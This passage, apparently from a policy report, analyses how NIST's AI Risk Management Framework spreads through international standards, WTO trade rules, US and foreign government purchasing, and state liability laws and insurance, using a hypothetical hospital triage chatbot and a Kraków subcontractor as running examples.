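NIST wants international standards to incorporate the AI RMF, arguing that this would make the framework more valuable to its users. NIST (2023) calls alignment with international standards a top priority. Most of this work goes through SC 42, the AI subcommittee that ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set up in 2017. Its standards include ISO/IEC 42001.

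Countries vote in SC 42 through their national standards bodies, so NIST has no vote there. The US member is the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private organisation. ANSI relies on INCITS, whose AI committee agrees on US positions and chooses experts. Its members include companies, universities and government agencies, among them NIST. If NIST wants to add text to an ISO standard, it first has to persuade the other members of that committee.

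The US experts then take the paragraph to an SC 42 working group, where experts from other countries can rewrite it. The group's text goes through committee drafts and comments before a formal ballot. It passes if at least two-thirds of the participating countries that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. The United States has one vote, the same as China or Singapore. It has some advantages, because ANSI runs SC 42's secretariat and American companies can afford to send many experts. NIST also chairs the committee that coordinates federal agencies' positions on standards.

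NIST uses "zero drafts" to try to influence standards before the formal process begins. It collects comments on a topic, writes a fairly complete text and offers it to a standards organisation as a starting point. The first zero draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, was released in July 2026. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation* (2026), it contains templates for describing datasets and models consistently, which could help organisations that cannot afford to develop their own. NIST accepted comments until 16 September and plans further rounds before it submits the text. A second zero draft, on testing and evaluation, had reached the outline stage by March.

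Committees often keep the structure of the text they start from, so whoever writes the first draft has more influence than a commenter. Zero drafts also let small organisations comment without joining a standards committee and attending its meetings for years. But the standards organisation can still rewrite or reject the draft. ISO's normal schedules run from 18 to 36 months, so a standard based on the July text is unlikely before 2028.

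NIST's stated motives may make foreign delegates cautious. In slides for its outside advisers, NIST (2026) listed "dominate in the AI technical standards arena" as one aim of its AI programme, and linked the zero drafts to a White House instruction to advocate vigorously in standards bodies. Delegates who remember how Dual_EC_DRBG entered an ISO standard have reason to read American drafts closely. However, a documentation template is much easier to check than a random-number generator, and NIST published its template before any committee had to vote on it.

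### World Trade Organization rules

An ISO standard has a legal advantage over NIST guidance. Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a government must base mandatory product rules on "relevant international standards" where they exist, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, such as protecting health. A rule that follows the standard and serves such an aim is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade unless another member shows otherwise.

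Suppose Brazil requires certain documentation for AI software in imported X-ray machines. The requirement benefits from that presumption if it copies an ISO standard, but not if it copies a NIST document. In the second case, an exporting country could ask why Brazil ignored ISO.

In 2000 the WTO committee responsible for the agreement adopted six principles for making international standards. NIST's work on the AI RMF meets some of them better than others:

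| Principle | What it requires | The AI RMF |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Publishing drafts and leaving time for comments | Largely met |
| Openness | Allowing bodies from all WTO members to take part at every stage | Partly met: foreigners can comment but cannot become members |
| Impartiality and consensus | Favouring no country and seeking agreement | Not met: NIST decides, and the White House can instruct it |
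| Effectiveness and relevance | Responding to real regulatory and market needs | Arguable, since the text sets no thresholds |
| Coherence | Avoiding overlap with other international standards | Partly met, with the help of crosswalks |
| Development dimension | Helping developing countries take part | Weakly met: the text is free, but poorer countries have no role in approving it |

A single agency's guidance almost certainly does not qualify as an international standard under WTO rules. In 2012, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled on a dispute between Mexico and the United States over "dolphin-safe" labels on tuna. Mexico relied on a definition from a regional agreement that countries could join only by invitation. The Appellate Body agreed with the United States that this was not an international standard, because the body behind a standard must be open to all WTO members. The same argument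 would exclude the AI RMF. The United States has long maintained that organisations other than ISO can qualify by following the WTO's six principles for international standards, but that position helps private bodies with open membership more than it helps NIST.

The rule has limits even for ISO standards. It applies to goods, whereas a chatbot that a hospital uses over the internet is probably a service, and the WTO's agreement on services gives standards a weaker role. Enforcement has also been difficult since late 2019, when the Appellate Body stopped hearing appeals because the United States had blocked new appointments. Governments can still recommend the AI RMF as voluntary guidance, but binding product rules based on NIST's ideas are easier to defend under WTO law once ISO has adopted those ideas.

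### The instruction to revise the AI RMF

In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the AI RMF. The instruction was part of *America's AI Action Plan*, which describes AI as a race for global dominance. The plan justified the instruction in a passage on free speech, which says that AI systems should be built with free expression in mind and that those the government buys should reflect truth, not social engineering. On this view, even voluntary federal guidance about misinformation can push companies to suppress lawful opinions.

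The case against the deletions is partly about accuracy. A system can work well on average and badly for a particular group, and an organisation can only find this out by testing groups separately. In 2019 NIST tested face-recognition software and found that some algorithms produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for Black and Asian faces than for white ones. The hospital with the triage chatbot has a similar reason to check how well the chatbot serves patients who struggle with English. The instruction doesn't mention bias or fairness, so NIST could keep its guidance on such tests. How much is lost depends on how broadly NIST interprets the three topics.

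NIST has a lot of room to interpret the wording. It could remove only the phrase "climate change", or also remove the subcategory on the environmental impact of training and running models. It could edit Govern 3, the category under which organisations are meant to prioritise diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in their risk work, or delete it altogether.

NIST's March 2026 slides listed a revised AI RMF among future work, but the agency appears not to have released a draft by early December 2026, more than 16 months after the instruction.

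Broad deletions would affect the crosswalks. The 2023 Singapore table matches Govern 3 to items under eight of AI Verify's 11 principles. The Japanese table has a topic for diversity and another for environmental impact. If NIST applied the same instruction to the Generative AI Profile, it could delete four actions on environmental impact, all of which IMDA matched to the same AI Verify process. Singapore and Japan would not have to change their own texts, so an American decision would make the frameworks diverge. If NIST deleted Govern 3 and renumbered the later categories, every foreign reference to Govern 4, 5 or 6 would be wrong.

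Crosswalks can take years to update after a standard changes. In January 2023 NIST published a crosswalk to the final draft of ISO/IEC 23894, a standard on AI risk management. ISO issued the finished standard the following month, but the revised crosswalk on NIST's list, by INCITS, dates from August 2025.

Foreign governments can avoid some of the trouble by citing version 1.0 by number, since a public document doesn't disappear when its author replaces it. They may still hesitate to rely on later versions if they expect each new president to edit them. The White House does not control passages that SC 42 has already put into an ISO standard.

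### "Super intelligence" and the ISO vocabulary

The second change is to the technology's name. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), President Trump's September order on the term "super intelligence" (SI), applies to new official documents. Existing regulations, contracts and other published documents stay as they are, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026). The AI RMF 1.0 therefore keeps its name, but a revised version would probably have to use the new term.

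For now, "super intelligence" means the same thing as "artificial intelligence". NIH's *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026) takes the statutory definition of AI and replaces "Artificial" with "[Super]". A spreadsheet tool that predicts hospital admissions can count as super intelligence under this definition, although researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in almost every field.

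Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes the order's official reason for the change at length. According to the order, today's systems far exceed what people imagined when they first spoke of artificial intelligence, and they amplify human ingenuity instead of merely imitating it. Trump has also said that "artificial" makes the technology sound like a hoax. Lawler (2026), in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, reports another motive, the fear among leaders in Washington and Silicon Valley that public hostility to AI and data centres will slow development. The new name has not caught on so far. In a YouGov poll that Lawler cites, 53 per cent of respondents thought "artificial intelligence" the better term and 9 per cent preferred "super intelligence".

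NIST adopted the term quickly. By 30 September, the day after the order, it had retitled its main AI page *Super intelligence*. In October its draft on general technology risk, *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), listed super intelligence next to cybersecurity and privacy. In November CAISSI asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

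The clearest conflict with international vocabulary is in NIST's new SP 2400 series. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), a draft of 9 November, classifies attacks on AI systems and defines the terms for them. NIST (2026) says it should inform other standards by "establishing a common language" for the field. But the draft uses the term "SI systems" for the systems under attack, while ISO/IEC 22989 uses "AI systems". One of the five authors works at Britain's AI Security Institute, whose name uses the older term. NIST also describes the previous edition's series, NIST AI 100-2, as "historical", so a foreign guideline that cites it now refers to a discontinued series.

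A reader who knows about the order can read "AI" wherever NIST writes "SI". Dickey sees a terminology problem for companies' governance programmes, and Wiley warns of complications if federal terms diverge from those in international standards and state laws. The risk of confusion is greatest for foreign readers. A ministry in Jakarta reading NIST guidance on "SI systems" could reasonably assume that it covers only the most powerful models, not software for screening job applicants.

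The difference will be more visible at international meetings. *US diplomats told to use term 'super intelligence' not 'artificial intelligence'* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the State Department told diplomats in its international organisations bureau to use "super intelligence" before the order. *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that in October the department extended the term to all its speeches, emails and official titles, but left legal language and historical records unchanged. The order does not cover private employees, so in a US delegation to SC 42, a NIST scientist may have to write "SI" in official papers while a Microsoft engineer writes "AI", as ISO does. NIST will also have to choose between the terms when it submits its zero draft on AI documentation, which it wrote before the order.

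Other American officials have refused to follow. Giella reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Federal agencies are also inconsistent. Half of the 12 science projects in a Department of Energy announcement about super intelligence still have "AI" in their descriptions.

The change would affect more than wording if Congress gave SI its own definition. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft one. If the new definition covered fewer or more systems than ISO's, readers could no longer swap one term for the other, and anyone writing a crosswalk would have to check whether each row still compared the same things. Representative Ted Lieu predicts that from next year Congress will reserve "SI" for frontier language models that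 are close to superintelligence or have reached it. A law about SI would then cover only a handful of models, even though NIST guidance used the same term for every AI system in use.

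## Government purchasing

A government can require companies to follow the AI RMF as a condition of sale, whereas a crosswalk leaves them free to ignore it. The US government has done this with other NIST documents. Federal agencies' demand for FIPS 140 validation shaped encryption products sold worldwide, and the Pentagon is requiring suppliers to get certified against a NIST cybersecurity document. The government has done much less with the AI RMF. The White House's purchasing guidance recommended the framework in 2024, but the memos that replaced it in April 2025 do not mention it. There is little evidence that foreign governments require it when they buy AI.

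### From a memo to a supplier in Kraków

Federal purchasing rules reach companies in stages. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, sends agencies a memo on how to buy AI. An agency turns the memo into requirements in a solicitation, the document that invites companies to bid. The winning bidder, called the prime contractor, signs a contract containing those requirements. If the contract has a flow-down clause, the prime contractor must also impose the requirements on its subcontractors, including those abroad.

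Suppose a Department of Veterans Affairs hospital buys the triage chatbot from a contractor in Virginia, and a software firm in Kraków runs the component that translates patients' messages from Spanish into English. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) presumes that AI used to assess patients' risks is "high-impact", so the department must complete an impact assessment before it deploys the chatbot. The assessment must summarise the data used to develop and test the system, and only the Kraków firm has that information for the translation component. The department therefore asks for it in the solicitation, the Virginia company promises it in the contract, and the subcontract obliges the Kraków firm to supply it. The firm accepts this American requirement because it wants the work, not because Polish law imposes it.

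| Stage | Where the obligation is written | Who checks | How it can get lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMB to the department | Memo | OMB, through the department's reports | The department's chief AI officer waives a practice |
| Department to bidders | Solicitation | The department's purchasing staff | Staff leave the requirement out or word it vaguely |
| Department to the Virginia company | Contract clause | The department, through documents and tests | The department accepts the documents without testing |
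| Virginia company to the Kraków firm | Flow-down clause | The Virginia company | The company accepts a signed statement as proof |
| Kraków firm to its own suppliers | A further flow-down clause | The Kraków firm | A supplier falls outside the clause's definition of a subcontractor |

The department has no contract with the Kraków firm, so if the firm breaks its promise, the department normally has to pursue the Virginia company, which can then pursue the firm. Each company tends to check only the next one in the chain, so the department may know very little about suppliers two or three steps away. Testing the finished chatbot can reveal some problems that the paperwork misses. For example, a test with Spanish messages could catch the error if the translation component mistranslates "pressure in my chest" as something harmless.

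The department could impose the AI RMF in the same way, by requiring bidders to follow it. Following the framework would then be a contractual duty for the Virginia company and, with a flow-down clause, for the Kraków firm. But the duty would be hard to enforce, because the framework has no pass mark. A stricter clause would name particular subcategories, list the documents to deliver and set the department's own limit, such as a miss rate below 2 per cent.

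### What OMB requires of agencies

OMB only recommended the AI RMF in federal purchasing, even when it was most favourable to the framework. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (OMB, 2024) set minimum practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety, and required agencies to stop using systems that did not meet them by 1 December 2024, subject to extensions and waivers. Using the framework was not one of those practices, but OMB "encouraged" agencies to draw on it for additional ones, along with international standards and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a White House statement of principles.

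A second memo that year, on buying AI, referred agencies to the AI RMF and the Blueprint for more specific advice. In that memo, OMB (2024) said contract terms for face recognition should address requirements for vendors to submit their systems to NIST for evaluation. NIST can run such a system on a set of photographs and count its errors, so this term would give an agency a result to compare across vendors, which a promise to follow the AI RMF would not.

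OMB replaced both memos on 3 April 2025. Neither replacement mentions NIST or the AI RMF. The new memo on using AI requires seven practices for high-impact systems:

- testing before deployment
- an impact assessment
- monitoring for problems after deployment
- training for the people who operate the system
- human oversight
- a way for affected people to get a human review and appeal
- a way for users and the public to give feedback

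Much of this work is also in the AI RMF, under Map, Measure and Manage, so an agency that had already used the framework would have many of the records it needed. OMB may have taken the practices from elsewhere, though, and its version is stricter. Someone who did not develop the system has to review the impact assessment, and a named official has to sign to accept the remaining risk. Agencies had a year to document the practices and then had to stop any high-impact use that did not comply. A chief AI officer can waive a practice that would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical operations, but has to report the waiver to OMB.

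OMB's companion memo on purchasing, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), puts these practices into contracts. It applies to solicitations issued from 30 September 2025, 180 days after its release, and to older contracts when an agency extends them. Contracts must cover privacy, data ownership and, for high-impact uses, the seven practices. They must also bar suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without permission, and let the agency test the system regularly. For its own independent tests, the agency must use data it has chosen, which the supplier should not be able to see. In the triage example, the Veterans Affairs hospital could withhold a set of old patient messages from the supplier and measure the miss rate on them itself.

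The purchasing memo makes large exceptions for national security systems, AI that a contractor uses only incidentally in its work, and common commercial products such as a word processor with AI features. It also states a policy of buying American and maximizing the use of AI developed and produced in the United States. The Kraków firm could therefore meet every technical requirement and still lose the contract to an American competitor.

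OMB added terms for large language models in December 2025. Agencies must ask for models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, two principles from a July 2025 executive order, not from the AI RMF.

Suppliers may keep using the framework anyway. Legal commentary on Mondaq, a site that republishes articles by law firms, suggested after the April memos that companies hoping to sell AI to the government could benefit from checking their practices against the AI RMF. This is sensible because OMB does not prescribe a method for every practice. The Federation of American Scientists found that agencies and vendors can struggle to combine AI guidance with the older purchasing rules, particularly in deciding when to do a risk assessment. A shared framework might reduce that confusion, but a company that uses it to prepare for a sale is following its lawyers' advice rather than meeting a condition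 of the sale.

### The General Services Administration's AI clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other agencies can order from, so one of its standard clauses can reach many suppliers. GSA spent much of 2026 writing a standard clause for AI. The first public draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered AI in general and defined "American AI Systems" as those developed and produced in the United States. In June GSA narrowed the clause to large language models but extended it to the whole supply chain. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) noted in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the clause would reach developers and service providers who might have no part in the main contract.

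Suppliers objected. PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, called the flow-down duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Such a developer may not know that a federal contractor is using its model. But the association welcomed a shift towards risk-based screening of foreign ownership. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026).

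GSA largely accepted that argument in the final clause, which took effect on 19 October 2026. The flow-down duties now apply only to subcontractors that handle government data. If the Veterans Affairs hospital ordered its chatbot through GSA, the Kraków firm would be covered if patients' messages passed through its servers, but probably not if it sold the same translation software to the Virginia company, which ran it on its own machines. This is a reasonable way to protect data but a poor way to find out whether a component is safe, because a supplier can introduce a dangerous error without seeing a patient's message.

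The prime contractor does most of the checking. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the contractor must make its best efforts to investigate subcontractors, and can use their signed statements and its own records to show compliance. It has 72 hours to report a material violation, and seven days to report a change that materially weakens a model's safeguards, makes its output more biased or worsens its performance. GSA kept the right to run automated assessments of the model for bias, truthfulness and safety, and to suspend its use at any time. An agency that ran these assessments would depend less on its suppliers' paperwork.

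None of the duties Will describes involves the AI RMF. The clause does cite another NIST document, SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls, for its treatment of open-source software. That citation helps define which components are exempt from the flow-down of rules on foreign control, so a few lines of NIST guidance have contractual force there.

| Document | What it makes mandatory | Place of the AI RMF |
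|---|---|---|
| OMB memo on using AI, March 2024 (rescinded) | Minimum practices for AI affecting rights or safety | Recommended as a source of extra practices |
| OMB memo on buying AI, 2024 (rescinded) | Contracts that secure those practices | Recommended for more specific advice |
| OMB memo on using AI, April 2025 | Seven practices for high-impact AI | Absent |
| OMB memo on buying AI, April 2025 | Contract terms on data, privacy, testing and the seven practices | Absent |
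| GSA clause, October 2026 | Data protection, notices and checks on subcontractors | No role in the duties that Will describes |

GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", an approved departure from its normal regulations that it can use before formal rulemaking. It can withdraw the clause or make it permanent later, after another round of public comments. An individual agency could still put the AI RMF in its own solicitations. No general federal rule requires agencies to do so, but Lieu's bill would.

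### How NIST guidance became a certified duty for defence suppliers

The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme shows how government purchasing can make a NIST document binding on suppliers. The programme draws on SP 800-171, which NIST first published in 2015. The document contains 110 security requirements for contractors' computers that hold sensitive but unclassified government information, such as engineering drawings. The Pentagon wrote it into its contracts, gave suppliers until the end of 2017 to implement it, and required them to pass the duty on to subcontractors that handled the information.

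For several years, Pentagon suppliers promised to meet the requirements by signing the contract, and nobody routinely checked whether they did. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general audited a selection of contractors and found that they had not consistently implemented the requirements. Some lacked multifactor authentication or strong passwords, and Pentagon offices had not verified that contractors' networks met the requirements.

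From late 2020, the Pentagon asked suppliers to score their own cybersecurity on a scale from −203 to 110 and submit the result. The scores made suppliers' claims more specific, but not necessarily more accurate. According to the Justice Department, the Massachusetts contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104 in January 2021. An outside consultant told the company in July 2022 that its score was actually −142. MORSECORP did not correct the figure until June 2023, after the government had subpoenaed it. In 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle claims that it had misled the government about its cybersecurity. One case cannot establish how common false scores were, but this one went uncorrected for more than two years.

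CMMC adds outside checks. A supplier that handles only basic contract information assesses itself against 15 simple requirements each year. A supplier that handles more sensitive information must meet all 110 requirements in SP 800-171, and for most such contracts an independent assessor must certify it every three years. The small group of suppliers working on the most sensitive programmes faces 24 extra requirements and a government assessment. A senior official at each company must affirm every year that the company still complies. The prime contractor must make sure that a subcontractor has the right CMMC status before giving it the work.

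The Pentagon began putting CMMC into contracts on 10 November 2025, starting mainly with self-assessments. It scheduled outside certification to become a regular condition of new contracts a year later, with full implementation in November 2028. In the programme rule of October 2024, it estimated that about 76,600 of 221,300 affected companies would need an outside certificate, and that the assessment and yearly affirmations would cost a small company about $105,000 over three years. The Pentagon left the cost of meeting the 110 requirements out of this figure because companies had already agreed to meet them. Companies that had agreed but not complied would have to pay for that work as well as the assessment.

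Foreign suppliers have no general exemption. If the Kraków firm handled sensitive drawings for an American defence contractor, it would need the same certificate as a competitor in Ohio. A certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, the main international standard for information security, would not replace it. The firm might decide that a small American contract was not worth the expense of certification. The rule would then reduce the number of suppliers without improving security abroad.

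Some allied governments have responded by building similar rules into their own defence purchasing. Japan's defence ministry began applying a cybersecurity standard modelled on SP 800-171 to its contracts in 2023. Canada launched a certification programme for defence suppliers in March 2025, based on a Canadian adaptation of SP 800-171. These are much stronger cases of adoption than a crosswalk, because a company that doesn't comply can lose a contract. But both countries are close military partners of the United States, and their companies want American defence work, so they are weak evidence of how governments without those ties would behave.

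Even here, the US and Canadian requirements differ. NIST published a third revision of SP 800-171 in May 2024, but CMMC still uses the second so that suppliers have a fixed target. Canada based its version on the third, so a Canadian company that sells to both governments has to work with two editions of NIST's requirements.

The Pentagon could not simply repeat this process with the AI RMF. An assessor can check whether a company uses multifactor authentication on the accounts where SP 800-171 requires it, but would have no basis for calling a company's AI risk tolerance too high. Congress took a narrower approach in the defence authorisation act for 2026, telling the Pentagon to develop AI security requirements that could extend existing programmes such as CMMC. Such requirements can protect a model from theft or tampering, which is only one part of what the AI RMF covers.

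### Purchasing by other governments

A foreign tender makes the AI RMF binding if the buyer can reject a bid or end a contract because the supplier did not follow it. If the buyer only lists the framework as useful reading, a supplier can ignore it without penalty. There is evidence of non-binding references abroad, but no well-documented case of a national government making the framework binding as a general rule. Individual tenders may do so, but nobody systematically counts them.

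Britain has come fairly close to using NIST's AI RMF in government purchasing. In November 2024 its technology department consulted on AI Management Essentials, a self-assessment questionnaire for companies that draws on the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU's AI Act. The department was considering whether to build the questionnaire into government purchasing. That would have brought NIST's ideas into British tenders, but mixed with material from the two other sources, and only the companies themselves would have checked their answers.

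Australia's Voluntary AI Safety Standard of September 2024 gave organisations advice on buying AI and aligned it with the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001. It did not require government buyers to demand either, and the government replaced it with shorter guidance a year later.

Other governments rely mainly on their own texts. Japan's Digital Agency issued guidance in May 2025 for ministries that buy generative AI, with checklists for choosing suppliers and writing contracts. The guidance builds on Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, which NIST compared with the AI RMF in its crosswalk, so a supplier can meet its terms without consulting the American framework. Canada requires federal departments to complete a Canadian questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before they automate certain decisions, whether they build or buy the system. For Singapore and the Gulf states, there is too little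 public evidence to establish whether tenders name the AI RMF.

As with product rules, trade law gives many of these governments a reason to prefer ISO standards. Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement, buyers should base technical specifications on international standards where these exist and are appropriate. The agreement binds Japan, Singapore, Australia, Canada and Britain for the purchases it covers. If a ministry asked bidders to follow the AI RMF instead of ISO/IEC 42001, a losing bidder could object, so a cautious ministry would at least add "or equivalent".

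## Liability law and insurance

A company that sells nothing to the government may still follow the AI RMF because it fears a lawsuit or wants affordable insurance. The legal incentive is modest. Courts can accept use of the framework as evidence of care, and Texas offers a narrow defence to companies that follow NIST's Generative AI Profile, but Colorado abandoned a similar defence in 2026. Insurance adds little incentive so far. Many US insurers are preparing to exclude generative AI from their coverage, and the standard exclusions apply even to customers that manage their risks well.

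### Reasonable care in court

Suppose a man describes heart attack symptoms to a hospital's triage chatbot, which advises him to stay at home, and he suffers lasting damage. If he sues for negligence, he has to show that the hospital owed him a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable hospital would have, and harmed him as a result. No statute lists what a reasonable hospital does with a chatbot, so each side calls expert witnesses, who can cite a voluntary standard such as the AI RMF.

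The framework can help either side. The hospital could produce its test report and the record of who approved the chatbot. The patient's lawyer could point out that NIST recommends monitoring the underlying language model and that nobody at the hospital did. If the hospital's records showed that it measured a miss rate of 4 per cent and went ahead, a jury might see either careful work or a known danger. The law firm Baker McKenzie advises companies that seek legal advice on AI risks to avoid waiving the confidentiality of that advice.

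American courts generally treat a voluntary standard or industry custom as evidence, not conclusive proof. In 1932, a federal appeals court held the owner of two tugboats liable for coal barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few other tug companies supplied them. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. By the same logic, a hospital that followed the AI RMF could still be held liable, and one that ignored it could avoid liability by showing that its other precautions were adequate.

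Because the AI RMF sets no thresholds, it is weaker evidence than a building code that fixes the height of a railing. A hospital can show that it stayed within its own risk tolerance of 5 per cent, but a jury still has to decide whether 5 per cent was reasonable.

### The Texas defence

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since January 2026, bans some uses of AI and requires health-care providers to tell patients when they use it. A company that breaks the act escapes liability if it discovers the violation through feedback, through testing, by following state agencies' guidelines, or through an internal review. Only a company relying on an internal review must also "substantially" comply with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework.

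Lawyers have read this provision differently, partly because it is badly drafted. DLA Piper (2025) presents compliance with a framework as a defence by itself. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* treats compliance as a condition attached to discovering the violation, a reading that fits the statute better.

The profile makes a difference in only a few situations. Suppose a Texas hospital leaves the required notice off the Spanish version of its chatbot. If an internal review finds the omission, the hospital has a defence, provided it has followed the profile. If a patient complains first, the hospital has a defence based on feedback, whether or not it follows a framework. If the attorney general finds the omission first, the hospital has neither defence, but it gets 60 days to correct the mistake before the attorney general can sue.

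The defence also does not cover the lawsuits a hospital probably fears most. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, so the man with the heart attack would sue for ordinary negligence, where the defence does not apply. Several of the act's bans cover only deliberate conduct, such as intentional discrimination. The act also presumes that a defendant used reasonable care unless the attorney general shows otherwise.

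The act does not define substantial compliance, so a company that wants the internal-review defence has to work out what to prove. Baker McKenzie's advice on complying with the AI RMF is a reasonable starting point. The firm suggests going through every action in NIST's Playbook, recording whether each is relevant and why, listing what the company does about it, then closing the gaps and repeating the exercise. Two companies could do this equally thoroughly and reach different conclusions about which actions matter, and a court would have to decide whether both had complied.

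Because the act refers to the "most recent version" of the profile, NIST can change what the Texas defence requires without a vote in Texas. If NIST removed actions on misinformation from the profile, companies would no longer need to consider them to qualify.

### Colorado's repeal

Colorado's original AI Act of 2024 gave the AI RMF a larger role. As IRMI, a publisher of insurance guidance, explains, a company had a defence if it discovered and corrected a violation through feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and otherwise complied with both the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001. In place of those two, it could follow another recognised framework at least as strict as the act, or one that the attorney general had designated. The defence applied only in actions brought by the attorney general, and the company had to prove that it met the conditions. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would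 have made part of that proof easier.

Probably no company ever used the defence. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the act in court, and President Trump criticised it in a December 2025 order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Colorado's attorney general agreed to suspend enforcement, according to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026). On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, about six weeks before the original duties were to take effect.

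The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers automated tools that materially influence decisions in areas such as jobs, loans and housing. It applies from 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* lists what legislators removed, including the defences and the duties to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination and to maintain a risk-management programme. In place of the framework defence, companies usually get 60 days to correct a violation. The attorney general can refuse this to a company that broke the law knowingly or repeatedly, and the provision expires in 2030.

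Suppose a company in Dublin sells CV-screening software to an employer in Denver. The new law will require the company to describe the software's intended uses, the kinds of data it trained the software on, and the software's known limitations, and to keep records for three years. A company that has worked through the AI RMF's Map function will already have much of this information, but the law gives it no credit for using the framework. Following the law is no defence to a discrimination claim. If a rejected applicant wins one, the court divides the fault between the Dublin company and the employer according to each one's share in the violation.

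### California's disclosure duty

California's law on frontier models, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies most strictly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and describe how they approach "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The law does not name NIST, although an earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to consider NIST guidance.

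A developer also has to comply with the framework it publishes. If it writes that it will test every new model with a particular NIST method and then skips a test, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. Voluntary guidance can therefore become binding, but only on a developer that promises to follow it. This gives developers a reason to describe their use of standards vaguely.

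California offers no general protection for following a standard, but it makes an exception for incident reports. The state's emergency office may designate a federal guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as California's. A developer may then choose to follow that document instead, but violates California law if it fails to meet the document's standards. Federal incident guidance could gain legal force this way, but only if its reporting requirements were as specific as California's, which include a 15-day deadline for most critical safety incidents.

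| Law | Role of NIST guidance | What the company has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, in force since January 2026 | Following the Generative AI Profile can support one of four routes to a defence | That it discovered the violation itself and, for the internal-review route, substantially complied with the profile or a comparable framework |
| Colorado, 2024 act (replaced) | The AI RMF, together with ISO/IEC 42001, could support a defence | That it discovered and corrected the violation and otherwise complied with both documents or an accepted alternative |
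| Colorado, 2026 act | None | That it gave the required notices and information and kept records |
| California, SB 53 | One possible source of the standards that developers must discuss | That it published a framework, described its approach to standards and kept its own promises |

These laws can apply to companies abroad. The Texas act covers anyone whose product or service Texans use, so the Kraków firm that translates patients' messages could fall under it without an American office. California's law defines frontier developers by computing power, not nationality. A foreign company that uses NIST's profile to prepare for the Texas act may find it cheaper to apply the same procedures at home than maintain two systems.

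The penalties are small for a large company. Texas can charge up to $200,000 for a violation that cannot be corrected and up to $40,000 a day for one that continues. It may struggle to collect from a firm with no American assets. Private lawsuits are a bigger financial threat, since compensation for one badly injured patient can reach millions of dollars. They are also the main reason to buy liability insurance.

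### Applying for insurance

If the small vendor of the triage chatbot applies for liability insurance, the insurer sends a questionnaire about its revenue, customers and any past claims. The insurer may also ask who tests the chatbot, who can switch it off, and whether the vendor follows the AI RMF or holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. There is no reliable count of insurers that ask about the AI RMF.

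Answers on an insurance application matter even if nobody checks them at the time. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued an Illinois electronics company, International Control Services, which had made a claim after a ransomware attack. Travelers argued that the company had misstated its use of multifactor authentication when it applied, and the two sides agreed to cancel the policy. A vendor that falsely says it follows the AI RMF could also lose its coverage, although that statement is much harder to disprove than one about multifactor authentication.

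The insurer then sets a price. In simplified form:

premium = chance of a claim × average cost of a claim × loading

The loading covers the insurer's expenses, profit and a margin for uncertainty. In an illustration with invented figures, a claim costs $500,000 on average, the loading is 1.5, and following the framework reduces the yearly chance of a claim from 2 to 1.5 per cent.

| Case | Chance of a claim | Expected loss | Premium |
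|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor does not follow the framework | 2% | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| Vendor follows it and the insurer can verify this | 1.5% | $7,500 | $11,250 |
| Insurer cannot tell vendors apart, and 40% follow it | 1.8% | $9,000 | $13,500 |

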